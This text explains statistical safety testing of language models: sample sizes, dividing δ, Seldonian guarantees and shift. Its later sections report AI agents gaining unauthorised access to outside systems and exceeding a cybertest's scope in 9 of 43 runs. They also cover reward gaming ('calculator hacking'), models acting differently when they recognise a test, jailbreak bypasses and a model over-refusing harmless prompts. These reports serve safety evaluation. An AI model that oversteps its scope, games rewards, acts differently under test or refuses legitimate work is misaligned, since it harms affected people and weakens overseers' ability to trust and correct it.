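Adding a few prompts can lower an acceptable model's chance of passing. With 472 prompts the test allows no harmful responses, so a model with a true rate of 0.2% passes 39% of the time, compared with 55% for 299 prompts. One more prompt raises its chance to 76%, because the test then allows one harmful response. *KinyaMed* (2026) guards against such jumps when it plans a test of how often critical medical cases get classed as routine. It requires at least an 80% chance of success at the chosen size and at each of the next nine sizes. Showing a rate below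 1% when the true rate is 0.2% then takes 720 cases, with half of a 5% error allowance assigned to the upper bound. If the whole 5% were assigned to the upper bound, 628 cases would be enough.

The number of held-out prompts needed depends far more on the distance between the true rate and the limit than on the number of tests. In an example from *Available Guardrails*, the limit on errors is 10%, the true error rate is 5%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of passing. Certifying one group of cases takes 179 examples. Certifying 50 groups separately, with the allowed risk divided among them, takes 450 examples per group. If the true error rate is 9% instead of 5%, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407.

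### How much data to hold out

The safety test depends on the number of held-out prompts, not on their share of the data, so holding out 60%, as the Seldonian tutorials do, and about 5%, as HC-RLHF does, can both be reasonable. Seldonian ML's loan tutorial has records of 1,000 people, so it holds out 600, while HC-RLHF holds out 4,000 prompts. Holding out 60% would have shrunk HC-RLHF's margin at δ = 0.1 from 0.020 standard deviations to 0.006, but training would have lost more than half its prompts.

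The loan tutorial also shows how to check whether a dataset is large enough, by running the whole algorithm 50 times at each of 15 data sizes and recording how often it returns a solution. Those 750 runs take little compute for a small credit model but are infeasible for a large language model. A developer can instead estimate the candidate's harm rate from the selection prompts, then choose $m$ using the formula for the chance of passing.

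For language models, the safety test doesn't have to take data away from training, because preference training needs comparisons and the safety test needs only prompts. A service with many users has plenty of prompts, so the limit on the size of its safety set is the cost of judging the responses.

Testing a constraint on one category requires enough prompts from that category. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) tests filters meant to catch malicious inputs, and it calculates its bound on missed attacks from the malicious examples alone. If 3% of a service's prompts concern self-harm, a random sample must contain about 10,000 prompts to include 299 about self-harm. Sampling directly from the category avoids the need for such a large sample.

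### Why several responses to one prompt are not separate tests

Generating more responses to the same prompts can't reveal failures on prompts outside the sample. Suppose a model always answers harmfully on slightly more than 0.1% of prompts and never on the others. A sample of 299 prompts will contain none of the prompts that trigger harmful answers about 74% of the time, and generating ten responses to each prompt will then give 2,990 harmless responses. If those responses were independent, they would be nearly enough for a limit of 0.1%, so a test that counted them as independent would accept the unsafe model in those cases.

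Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If each prompt has $n$ responses and ρ is the correlation between the results for the same prompt, then

$$\text{effective number of responses}=\frac{mn}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.5, the 2,990 responses are worth about 544 independent ones. With ρ = 1 they are worth 299.

Different prompts can overlap in the same way if they come from one template or source. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this on school mathematics problems. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only about half the time. The overlap was much weaker for programming tasks from the same software project, where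 ρ was about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as precise an estimate as 26 tasks chosen at random.

*KinyaMed* has the same problem, because its test cases come from a small set of seed phrases. It concludes that its effective sample size is closer to the number of seeds than to 720, the number of cases.

The simplest solution is to collect one response per prompt and exclude near-copies of prompts. A developer who wants several responses per prompt can average them into one score, as *GYROval* (2026) recommends for benchmarks, and then use a bound for scores between 0 and 1. For a fixed number of judgments, using new prompts always gives at least as much information as repeating old ones.

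### What happens when several candidates take the test

Suppose ten candidates are all just above the limit, and a developer tests each on its own fresh safety set at δ = 0.05. The chance that at least one passes can be as high as

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%$$

If the ten share one safety set, their results are no longer independent, but the chance still can't exceed 50% as long as the developer fixed all ten before seeing any results.

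Tuning a model against the safety set removes even that limit. In a hypothetical case, a candidate gives harmful responses to 12 of 1,000 safety prompts and fails. The developer reads the responses, trains the model to refuse those 12 prompts, and tests it again on the same set. The model now gives no harmful responses, so the exact bound puts its harm rate below 0.3%, even though its rate on new prompts is still about 1.2%.

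Holdout data can leak information even when an analyst uses them only to confirm patterns found in the training data, which many people would consider careful practice. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so that no classifier could be right more than half the time. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the labels in both the training and holdout data, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its measured accuracy on the holdout data was over 63%.

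A developer can safely return to a failed test to report the upper bound it produced. If a model fails a 1% limit with an upper bound of 1.3%, the developer can still state with 95% confidence that its rate is at most 1.3%, because the model and the data haven't changed. The developer still has to decide whether 1.3% is acceptable.

### Dividing δ

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest option for $K$ candidates, tests each one at $\delta/K$. For ten candidates and a total $\delta$ of 0.05, each test uses 0.005, and a model with no harmful responses needs 528 prompts instead of 299 to pass a 1% limit. With a hundred candidates, it would need 757. The correction has a larger effect on models with some failures. With 1,000 prompts, each of the ten candidates may give only two harmful responses instead of four, so a model with a true rate of 0.2% passes 68% of the time instead of 95%.

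This works even if the developer retrains after each failure, provided they learn only that the model failed and stop at the first pass. A third test, for example, happens only after two failures, so the third candidate is whatever the developer would build at that point. The safety set affects only whether the developer gets that far. Each candidate is fixed in advance in this sense, so the risks add up.

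Any further information weakens the argument. If the developer also learns how many of the 1,000 responses were harmful, there are up to 1,001 possible results, and each could lead to a different next candidate. To keep the second test's risk at 5%, the developer would have to divide that 5% by 1,001, and the test would need 986 prompts even if none of the responses were harmful. A developer who reads the responses learns far more than the count.

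A developer who doesn't know how many attempts they will need can divide δ unevenly among them. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a share of $1/(t(t+1))$ for attempt $t$ (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on). The shares never add up to more than 1, however many attempts there are.

Their method, REUSE, also handles searches that continue after a pass, as when an AI agent keeps improving a system and each accepted version becomes the new starting point. Such a search has many possible histories, and REUSE divides the allowed error among them. In their experiment, a language model proposed changes to a small classifier for 200 rounds, all judged on the same 2,000 examples. Accepting whichever change scored best led to 75 false improvements in 30 runs, nearly a fifth of all the changes accepted. REUSE accepted no false improvements, but neither did dividing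 the error equally among all comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show that counting histories was necessary. The equal split accepted so few changes, however, that accuracy rose by only 2.4 percentage points, compared with 7.0 for REUSE, which gives early rounds a larger share of the error.

### Testing in a fixed order

The developer can avoid dividing δ by testing models in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure, as described earlier. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this fixed sequence testing. The developer may return any model that passed.

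Suppose the three models in the earlier DPO example have true harm rates of 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.8%, and the most helpful model is also the most harmful. If the developer tests only the middle model on 4,000 prompts, it passes 98% of the time. If the developer tests all three in order from safest to most helpful, the safest almost always passes, the middle one usually passes, and the most helpful one passes about a third of the time. The total risk of accepting an unsafe model is still 5%, but the developer has to score up to three times as many responses.

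The order in which models are tested has to come from the selection prompts or general knowledge, never from the safety set. A bad order is still valid, but an early failure can end the procedure before the better models are tested.

### Fresh prompts and limited-access holdouts

If each attempt gets a fresh safety set, the developer can read every failure and add the old prompts to the training data. Fresh prompts keep a model from adapting to its test, but an unsafe model can still pass by luck. The ten candidates with a 40% chance of at least one wrongful pass all had fresh prompts. To keep the risk for the whole project at 5%, the developer has to divide δ among the attempts.

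Limited-access holdouts let a developer reuse one dataset by controlling what the developer learns from it. Thresholdout, which Dwork and colleagues introduced, compares a model's average score on the training data with its average on the holdout data. If the averages are close, it returns only the training average. If they differ, it returns the holdout average with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops returning results. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result of 63%.

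Thresholdout is a poor fit for limits on rare harm. The experiment treated averages up to four percentage points apart as close, which is too coarse for a limit of 1%. For ten questions, with an accuracy of one percentage point, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the published theorem requires about 100 million holdout examples. That is far more than a practical test could use, although Dwork and colleagues didn't intend the theorem's constants for direct use.

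Their second method, SparseValidate, returns only yes or no, as does *The Generic Holdout* (2018). That suits a safety test much better, since the developer mainly needs to know whether the model passed. A colleague or an outside auditor could keep the safety set, run each candidate on it and report only whether it passed. If the developer makes at most ten attempts and stops at the first pass, this takes the same 528 clean prompts as dividing δ by ten.

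## What does the guarantee cost in performance, and what is used when no model passes?

The guarantee can reduce performance in four ways. The constraint may rule out the best-performing model, and the margin for uncertainty also rules out some acceptable models. Training can't use the data held out for the safety test. Sometimes the algorithm returns no model, which leaves an older one in use. In published experiments, the loss ranged from a slight increase in prediction error to about four-fifths of the improvement training would otherwise have produced.

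### The constraint and the margin

In the line-fitting problem described earlier, the constraint raises the lowest possible mean squared error by 0.25, however much data there is. With 5,000 points, the doubled margin added another 0.09. By the same calculation, it would add only about 0.02 with 65,536 points, the largest size tested in UMass' *Plotting*.

The tutorial ran 1,000 trials at each data size. As the data grew, the algorithm returned solutions more often, but the share levelled off at around 80%. A rough calculation explains why. The search stops where the estimate from the candidate data is two margins away from the limit. That estimate has an error of its own, and so does the average on the safety set. The candidate fails if the two errors together use up more than one margin. More data shrinks the errors and the margin at the same rate, so the chance of passing doesn't change.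 With δ = 0.1, 40% of the data for candidate selection and 60% for the safety test, it is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.282}{\sqrt{1+0.6/0.4}}\right)=\Phi(0.81)\approx 79\%$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Tripling the margin in the search instead of doubling it would raise the figure to about 95%, but the chosen line would fit worse by one more margin. UMass leaves open whether this algorithm's return rate would approach 100% with unlimited data. The algorithm broke either limit in at most 0.5% of trials, far below the permitted 10%.

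For a language model, the margin can reduce helpfulness. In the earlier example with three DPO models, the widened bound ruled out the most helpful model, which scored 7.4 for helpfulness, so the procedure chose one that scored 7.1. With about 21,500 safety prompts instead of 4,000, the bound would have fallen just below the 1% limit, and the developer could have kept the more helpful model.

A guarantee that holds for any distribution needs an even wider margin. Thomas and colleagues simulated job applications and required that predictions of ability not favour one of two groups by more than a set amount. Their algorithm needed about 10,000 past applicants to return a solution more often than not when it used the t bound, and about 300,000 when it used Hoeffding's inequality.

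### Predicting students' grades

The same researchers also used real records of 43,303 students in Brazil. Their algorithms predicted each student's average grade over the first three semesters of university from nine entrance exams. On average, ordinary linear regression, a neural network and a random forest all predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The average errors for men and women differed by 0.27 or 0.28 grade points on a four-point scale.

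The Seldonian versions had to keep this gap below 0.05, with δ = 0.05. They always returned a solution, with gaps between 0.01 and 0.03 and slightly larger squared errors. Adding a penalty to ordinary regression worked only with the right weight. The gap was 0.26 at a weight of 0.1 and 0.04 at a weight of 1.

The perfect return rate applies to this dataset and doesn't establish how often the algorithm would fail on new ones. The researchers trained on all the students but one each time, so the 43,303 training sets were almost identical.

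A second experiment varied the data much more. The task was to predict whether a student's average would reach 3.0, under five definitions of fairness:

| Definition | What the limit applied to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Ratio of the two groups' rates of positive predictions | At least 0.8 |
| Demographic parity | Difference between those rates | At most 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | Difference in false negative rates | At most 0.2 |
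| Predictive equality | Difference in false positive rates | At most 0.2 |
| Equalized odds | Differences in both kinds of error | At most 0.35 |

For each definition and data size, Thomas and colleagues ran 250 trials and checked the resulting classifiers on other students. The Seldonian algorithms broke the limit in fewer than 5% of trials under all five definitions. With little data, they often returned no solution, and some of their classifiers were less accurate. With enough data, they returned solutions consistently and were about as accurate as the best alternatives, many of which were unfair. Two methods designed for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, always returned a classifier, but with small datasets they often broke the limits they were designed to enforce.

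So the cost was highest when data were scarce, which is also when the other methods failed most often.

### Adjusting insulin doses

In the insulin experiment, the algorithm chose among 27 preset ranges for two numbers in a dosing formula. With so few options, Thomas and colleagues tested each one on all the records instead of holding out data. They divided δ by 28 to cover the 27 options and the current treatment, which made the margin about 1.8 times as wide as for a single test at δ = 0.05. Holding out half the data for one test would have made it only 1.4 times as wide, but the algorithm would have had to pick its one candidate using the other half.

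The Seldonian algorithm began to return new treatments frequently after about 75 days of data. A similar algorithm without the safety constraint always proposed a new treatment, but it also needed about 75 days of data before at least 95% of its proposals were safe. Waiting for stronger evidence therefore lost little performance, because most of the delay fell in a period when changing the treatment would have been dangerous.

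Every treatment that the Seldonian algorithm returned also improved the overall objective, which penalises both high and low blood sugar. With no failures in 200 trials, the failure rate at a given data size is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. In further runs with ten simulated patients and 32 trials for each setting, failure rates stayed well below 5%.

However, the constraint covered only low blood sugar, and the new treatments often increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar. They still scored better on the overall objective, which treats low blood sugar as the more serious problem.

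### Fine-tuning a language model under a safety constraint

Entesari and Fazlyab measured how much their chance constraint reduces performance when a developer fine-tunes a language model on contaminated data. They first trained three open models on 5,000 safe answers. They then fine-tuned each on 1,000 examples, half from an ordinary task and half harmful requests with harmful answers. The ordinary tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news articles by topic and solving school mathematics problems.

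A classifier scored the models' answers to 700 harmful prompts that training had not used. These are the results for mathematics, averaged over three runs. Each cell gives the share of harmful answers, followed by the share of problems solved:

| Method | Qwen-3.5-4B | Qwen-3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning on the task | 35.0%, 17.0% | 54.6%, 25.0% | 78.6%, 17.5% |
| Fine-tuning with no defence | 63.7%, 63.3% | 68.1%, 30.0% | 89.4%, 35.5% |
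| Booster | 71.5%, 42.7% | 61.9%, 59.7% | 90.8%, 34.2% |
| SafeGrad | 49.5%, 54.2% | 61.3%, 31.7% | 82.4%, 35.8% |
| AsFT | 34.8%, 13.8% | 52.9%, 23.5% | 79.6%, 20.5% |
| SafeLoRA | 35.8%, 13.5% | 50.1%, 25.8% | 77.8%, 17.3% |
| Chance constraint | 36.0%, 26.7% | 54.8%, 32.5% | 79.4%, 26.8% |

Three other defences, Vaccine, Lisa and SaLoRA, gave more harmful answers than the chance constraint on all three models.

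The chance constraint kept harm close to its starting level, as intended, but it also reduced task performance, by an amount that varied between tasks. Fine-tuning the smaller Qwen model raised the share of mathematics problems it solved by 46 percentage points with no defence, but by only 10 with the constraint. On film reviews, the constraint lowered the same model's accuracy from 97.3% to 95.7% and its share of harmful answers from 54.6% to 34.0%. The constraint also roughly doubled the time per training step.

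Entesari and Fazlyab argue that the methods that produced less harm than theirs did so by learning less of the task. This fits the mathematics results for the smaller Qwen model. The results for the larger model are less clear, because SafeLoRA produced fewer harmful answers than their method on all three tasks and was also slightly more accurate on film reviews.

The constraint preserved the safety level of the models it started from, which were already more harmful than the original downloads. Training on safe answers had raised the larger Qwen model's harm score from 43.4% to 54.6%, and Llama's from 55.3% to 78.6%.

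### Data kept out of training

None of these experiments isolates the cost of holding out data, which a developer can often avoid by collecting extra prompts for the safety test. Some indirect evidence comes from Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, who trained models with DPO on all of a 259,000-pair collection and on parts of it. They measured how often Llama 3.2 3B resisted four sets of attack prompts:

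| Training data | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| 30,000 random pairs | 81.1% |
| 30,000 pairs chosen for variety | 96.6% |
| All 259,000 pairs | 97.7% |

If resistance rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of random pairs, holding out 5% of the full collection would lower resistance by about 0.4 percentage points, and holding out 60% would lower it by about 7. These estimates are rough. Going from 10,000 to 30,000 random pairs raised resistance by only 0.2 points, so the true curve isn't that regular. For a smaller model, Gemma 3 1B, the 30,000 chosen pairs produced higher resistance than the full collection.

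### Over-refusal

A model can meet a limit on harm by refusing to answer. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1.5% of questions, and the limit is 1%. If it refuses two out of every three questions at random, the answers it still gives are as likely to be harmful as before, but its harm rate across all questions falls to 0.5%. It will then pass a test with 4,000 questions about 98% of the time.

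Zhang and colleagues found over-refusal in a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on data selected with SDPO, which removes unstable examples before DPO training. The model resisted every attack in three of their test sets, but it also refused 39% of the harmless prompts in the WildJailbreak dataset. A test that counted only harmful answers would have ranked this model first.

Entesari and Fazlyab measured harm and task accuracy, neither of which shows whether a model refuses harmless requests. For example, a model could solve mathematics problems well but refuse to explain how to kill weeds.

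The model that refuses two-thirds of all questions would far exceed the medical example's 5% limit on refusals. To meet both limits, a model has to refuse mainly the questions it would otherwise answer harmfully. If the training method can't produce such a model, the algorithm will almost always return NSF, however much data the developer collects.

### What "no solution found" means in practice

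Thomas and colleagues explain that counting NSF as acceptable makes sense when a solution is already in place, because its user can keep it. They acknowledge that the framework may not work when someone has to make a new decision.

A company that gets NSF for its new chatbot will normally keep the old one running, which is often the reference model from which training started. The guarantee doesn't cover the old model. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, the algorithm returned 45 unsafe models and gave NSF 905 times. If the old model also exceeds the harm limit, users get an unsafe model in 950 of the 1,000 runs, even though the algorithm satisfies δ = 0.05.

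The developer can test the old model too. If both tests use δ = 0.025 and the developer uses only a model that passed, the total risk of deploying a model that exceeds the limit is at most 5%. If both models fail, the developer has to close the service, restrict it, send questions to people or openly accept a higher limit.

Rejecting a good model can also cause harm. Suppose the old model answers 3% of questions harmfully, the new one 0.8%, and the limit is 1%. With 4,000 safety prompts, the new model fails the test about two-thirds of the time. Each time it fails, the old model stays in use and gives 30,000 harmful answers per million questions instead of 8,000. The new model would almost always pass a test of a relative constraint, which requires only that it be less harmful than the old one. The developer could plan such a test in advance and give it part of δ. Passing it would show an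 improvement, but not that the new model meets the 1% limit.

A developer also can't tell from NSF alone what went wrong. The safety set may have been too small, the training may have missed an acceptable model, or no acceptable model may exist. In one version of the insulin experiment, Thomas and colleagues required that high blood sugar not become more common, and the algorithm returned NSF in every trial. They checked all 27 options and found that each would have either broken the constraint or made the overall result worse, so more data would not have helped. Developers can't check every possible language model this way, so they have to look for the cause in the selection results. Retesting on the same safety set uses up more of δ.

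A company can also hold back a model after internal tests without choosing a value for δ. Users then keep using the old model, as they would after NSF. But without a stated limit and δ, outsiders can't tell how likely the company's tests are to pass an unacceptable model.

### Mixing the new model with a safe one

*Conformal Policy Control*, mentioned earlier for its cap on probability ratios, offers an alternative to accepting or rejecting a model outright. The cap mixes a safe policy $\pi_0$ with a new policy $\pi_{\text{new}}$:

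$$\pi^{(\beta)}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\min\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x),\;\beta\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here β is the cap, unrelated to the β in DPO. The formula applies the cap, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large one gives the new policy.

In an invented example with three possible responses, the safe policy gives a brief answer 80% of the time, a detailed answer 19% and a harmful answer 1%. The new policy's probabilities are 10%, 80% and 10%:

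| Cap β | Brief | Detailed | Harmful | Average draws per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 (safe policy) | 80% | 19% | 1% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 5 |
| 2 | 20% | 76% | 4% | 2 |
| 10 (new policy) | 10% | 80% | 10% | 1 |

At β = 2, the mixture keeps nearly all of the increase in detailed answers but gives fewer than half as many harmful answers as the new policy.

The last column gives the computation required. To produce an answer, the system draws a response from the new policy and accepts it with probability $\min(1,\beta\pi_0/\pi_{\text{new}})$. If it rejects the response, it draws another. When β is small, drawing from the safe policy can be more efficient.

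The method chooses β from the safe policy's records, which show whether each past response broke the constraint:

1. Start with a cap so low that the mixture is the same as the safe policy.
2. Raise the cap in small steps. At each step, reweight the records to estimate the mixture's average harm, and include one imaginary response with the worst possible harm.
3. Stop when the estimate exceeds the user's limit α, and use the last cap before that.

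The resulting guarantee limits expected harm:

$$\mathbb{E}[L]\le\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon$$

$L$ is the harm of the next response, $B$ is the largest possible harm, and ε measures how much the chosen cap tends to change when one record is replaced by another. If α is 5%, $B$ is 1 and ε is 0.02, expected harm is at most 6.9%. The theorem assumes exact weights for the records, but these require too much computation, so the practical version approximates them.

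Even with ε at zero, this differs from a Seldonian guarantee. Suppose the method's cap gives a harm rate of 2% in 90% of deployments and 32% in the other 10%. The average is 5%, so the method meets a 5% limit on expected harm. A Seldonian algorithm with the same limit and δ = 0.05 could return a model that exceeds the limit in at most 5% of runs. But the Seldonian guarantee doesn't restrict how bad those failures are. If 5% of runs returned a model that always answered harmfully and the rest returned models exactly at the limit, the average harm rate would be 9.75%.

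A limit on expected harm implies a high-probability limit, but a much looser one. To guarantee a harm rate at or below 5% in at least 95% of deployments, a user relying only on the expected-harm limit would have to set α to 0.25%.

The medical question-answering test in *Conformal Policy Control* used a related method that removes doubtful claims from finished answers instead of mixing two policies. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the answers, and GPT-4o divided them into individual claims. The method removed every claim whose confidence score was below a threshold, and the user set a limit on the share of the remaining claims that were false.

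Raising the threshold doesn't always reduce the share of false claims. If an answer has two true claims and one false one, removing a true claim raises the false share from a third to a half. The method therefore starts from the strictest threshold and relaxes it until the estimated share would exceed the limit. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average share of false claims stayed at or below the limit at every level tested. The method kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives, and often many more. One alternative, Learn then Test, removed more true claims to achieve its high-probability guarantee.

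The paper tested policy mixing on a tiny language model, with 14 million parameters, that proposed 32-token sequences for a simulated molecular design problem. After repeated DPO training with no cap, more than 80% of the model's proposals broke the design rules. With the cap, the share that broke them followed the chosen limit. Limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better designs than no cap, because the model wasted fewer attempts, but a chatbot would need a far stricter limit.

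Long responses would make mixing difficult for a chatbot. In the earlier example of a 200-token response, the new model was about 17,000 times as likely as the old one to produce the response. With a cap of 10, the system would accept that response about once in every 1,700 times it was drawn. The method also requires a policy whose expected harm is already within the limit, so it can't help a developer whose reference model is unsafe.

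## When does a passed test stop describing the deployed model?

A passed safety test puts an upper bound on the rate of harm under the conditions of the test. It stops describing the deployed model if users send different prompts, if the developer changes the model or its settings, if conversations run longer than the tested ones, or if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. The bound is still correct for the tested conditions, but users no longer experience the harm rate it applies to.

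For the medical service described earlier, the assumptions could fail like this:

| What the test assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Users send the same kinds of questions as before | A drug recall brings thousands of questions about one medicine |
| The model and its settings stay the same | The developer raises the temperature or fine-tunes the model on new data |
| Each patient asks one question and gets one answer | Patients ask follow-up questions and argue with the answers |
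| The model can't tell a test from real use | The test questions lack patients' usual details, and the model answers them more carefully |

Changes to the model or its settings are the easiest to handle because the developer makes them. Each change creates a new candidate, which needs a new test.

A developer who sells access to a model has less control, because customers add their own instructions. The developer could pair each safety prompt with the instructions of a randomly drawn customer. The guarantee would then cover the average over customers, but the model could still exceed the limit for some of them.

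### When users' prompts change

Suppose that questions about a new weight-loss drug make up 0.1% of the safety prompts. The model answers 30% of them harmfully, but only 0.2% of all other questions. Its overall harm rate is 0.23%, so it almost always passes a test with 4,000 prompts and a limit of 1%. Then the drug becomes popular, and questions about it grow to 5% of traffic. The harm rate is now

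$$0.05\times 30\%+0.95\times 0.2\%=1.69\%$$

The same model now exceeds the limit.

*Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) extended Seldonian algorithms to changes of this kind. Users of its algorithms, called Shifty, must name the attribute whose proportions will change, such as race or sex, and give each group's future share or a range for it. The algorithms need no data from the new population, but they assume that nothing changes within a group, so that the women in next year's data resemble the women in this year's.

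If the user knows the new shares, Shifty weights each observation by

$$\phi(t)=\frac{\text{new share of group }t}{\text{old share of group }t}$$

This is the simplest case, in which the constraint covers everyone. A constraint on a subset, such as the false positive rate for women, needs a longer formula. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of $g$ for the new population, and Shifty computes the t bound from the weighted values. If the user knows only a range for each share, Shifty searches for the combination of shares that gives the largest bound and tests with that bound. The weighted values usually vary more, which widens the margin, and allowing for the worst combination widens it further.

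Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on US census records, where it predicted who earned more than $50,000, and on the Brazilian student records described earlier. They required fairness between races while the proportions of men and women changed, or the reverse. Models from earlier methods, including ordinary Seldonian algorithms, sometimes broke the fairness limits after the change, but Shifty's models did not. Shifty rarely returned NSF, and with enough data its models were as accurate as those trained without a fairness guarantee. The researchers created the changes by resampling the records, which made Shifty's assumptions hold exactly, so the experiments don't show how often real changes fit those assumptions.

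Rare categories make the test unreliable even when the assumptions hold. In the drug example, each answer about the drug has a weight of 50, and a set of 4,000 safety prompts contains only about four such questions. A single harmful answer adds 1.25 percentage points to the estimate, which is enough to fail the model. But about 30% of the time none of these answers is harmful, and the t bound accepts an unacceptable model, although δ is 5%.

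Collecting more questions about the drug solves this problem. Suppose the developer tests the model on 300 drug questions and 4,000 other questions, and uses half of δ for each group. If the model answers eight of the other questions harmfully, the upper bound on the harmful answer rate for that group is 0.39%. The overall rate then stays below 1% as long as the upper bound for drug questions is at most 12.5%, which allows about 25 harmful answers out of 300. A model that answers 30% of the drug questions harmfully would almost certainly fail.

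The developer still has to guess which category will grow. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) avoids this guess by bounding the unfairness that a change of known size can cause, whatever its source. The simplest such bound for a harm rate is that replacing a share ε of the traffic raises the rate by at most ε. In the drug example, 4.9% of the traffic changed, so this bound allows a harm rate of up to 5.1%. A bound that covers every possible change is too loose to guarantee a 1% limit unless the change is tiny.

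### Users who search for harmful prompts

Shifty's assumption that each group stays the same fails when people try to break a model's safeguards. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon may try many wordings, keep one that works and post it online. The safety set may contain many questions about weapons but nothing like that wording, and no weighting of the existing prompts can fix that.

A low harm rate gives little protection against attackers who keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers who learn from their failures should need fewer attempts.

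The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced AI systems. Every system AISI tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, but the time its testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

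A developer could test a Seldonian constraint on a sample of attackers instead of a sample of prompts. For example, 299 people could each spend a day trying to break the candidate model. If none succeeded, the developer could state with 95% confidence that at most 1% of such attempts would succeed. That guarantee would cover attackers who resemble the testers in skill, tools and time, and it would stop applying as soon as someone published a new technique.

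### Rare and severe harm at scale

A model that meets a 0.1% limit on harmful responses can still give 10,000 of them in 10 million single-response conversations. Without a tail constraint or a separate limit for grave harms, all 10,000 could be dangerous medical errors. Even a limit of one in a million would allow ten harmful responses.

Some severe harms are rarer still. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from internal tests and training, and found no other case as severe. That is about one case per 120 million transcripts, and certifying a rate that low would take 360 million clean transcripts.

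But the four cases all came from cybersecurity tests that someone had connected to the internet by mistake. Three of them were among roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, a rate of about one in 47,000. An average over all 481 million transcripts would understate the risk under those conditions.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict harms too rare to appear in a test. An ordinary test records only whether a response was harmful, so a prompt with a one-in-a-million chance of producing harm looks the same as a perfectly safe one. They estimate that chance for each prompt, mostly from the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful response. They then study how the highest of these estimates grow as the number of prompts increases.

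Let $p_n$ be the level that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. The method assumes that, for large $n$,

$$-\ln p_n=C\,n^{-k}$$

and estimates $C$ and $k$ from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. In an invented example, the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing harm, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The formula then predicts a chance of about 0.2% for the riskiest in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

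Jones and colleagues tested risk forecasts on simulated requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. They also found that small risks add up over many prompts, so the total risk can be high even if no single prompt is very risky.

A developer can use these forecasts to anticipate harm that didn't appear in testing, but they can't replace an upper confidence bound. Across the experiments on the highest risk, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, whereas a bound with δ = 0.05 is allowed to be too low at most 5% of the time. The method also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as the test, and Jones and colleagues point out that real attackers may adapt.

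### Long conversations and agents

A test of single replies can greatly understate the risk of harm over a whole conversation. If each reply has an independent 0.1% chance of being harmful, a 20-reply conversation has about a 2% chance of containing at least one harmful reply. That is about 200,000 in every 10 million conversations. The figure could be higher if users lead the model towards a harmful answer step by step, which a test of first replies can't detect.

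The obvious remedy is to treat each conversation as a single test case and count it as harmful if any reply in it is harmful. At a limit of 1%, the developer then needs at least 299 conversations, however many replies each one contains. But someone has to play the user, and stored conversations don't fully solve this because their users were responding to an older model.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. They committed to forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour before they looked at the actual rates. In that study and their analyses of earlier models, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate in actual use.

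The largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. If a developer had set a limit of 10 per 100,000 and tested 100,000 simulated replies, a model with the forecast rate would have passed about 97% of the time.

The error came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools responded. When Williams and colleagues removed those differences, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that conversations changed only modestly between two successive models. A developer could allow for a similar change by testing against a limit of 0.4% instead of 1%, which takes at least 748 prompts rather than 299. The change to the next model could still be larger than past ones.

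The choice of unit matters even more for agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%), it took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. If each run had contained 200 actions, and each of those nine runs had included only one improper action, the rate per action would have been 0.1%.

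The result also belongs to its settings, since AISI had allowed internet access and the cyber safeguards used with Anthropic's general-release models were off.

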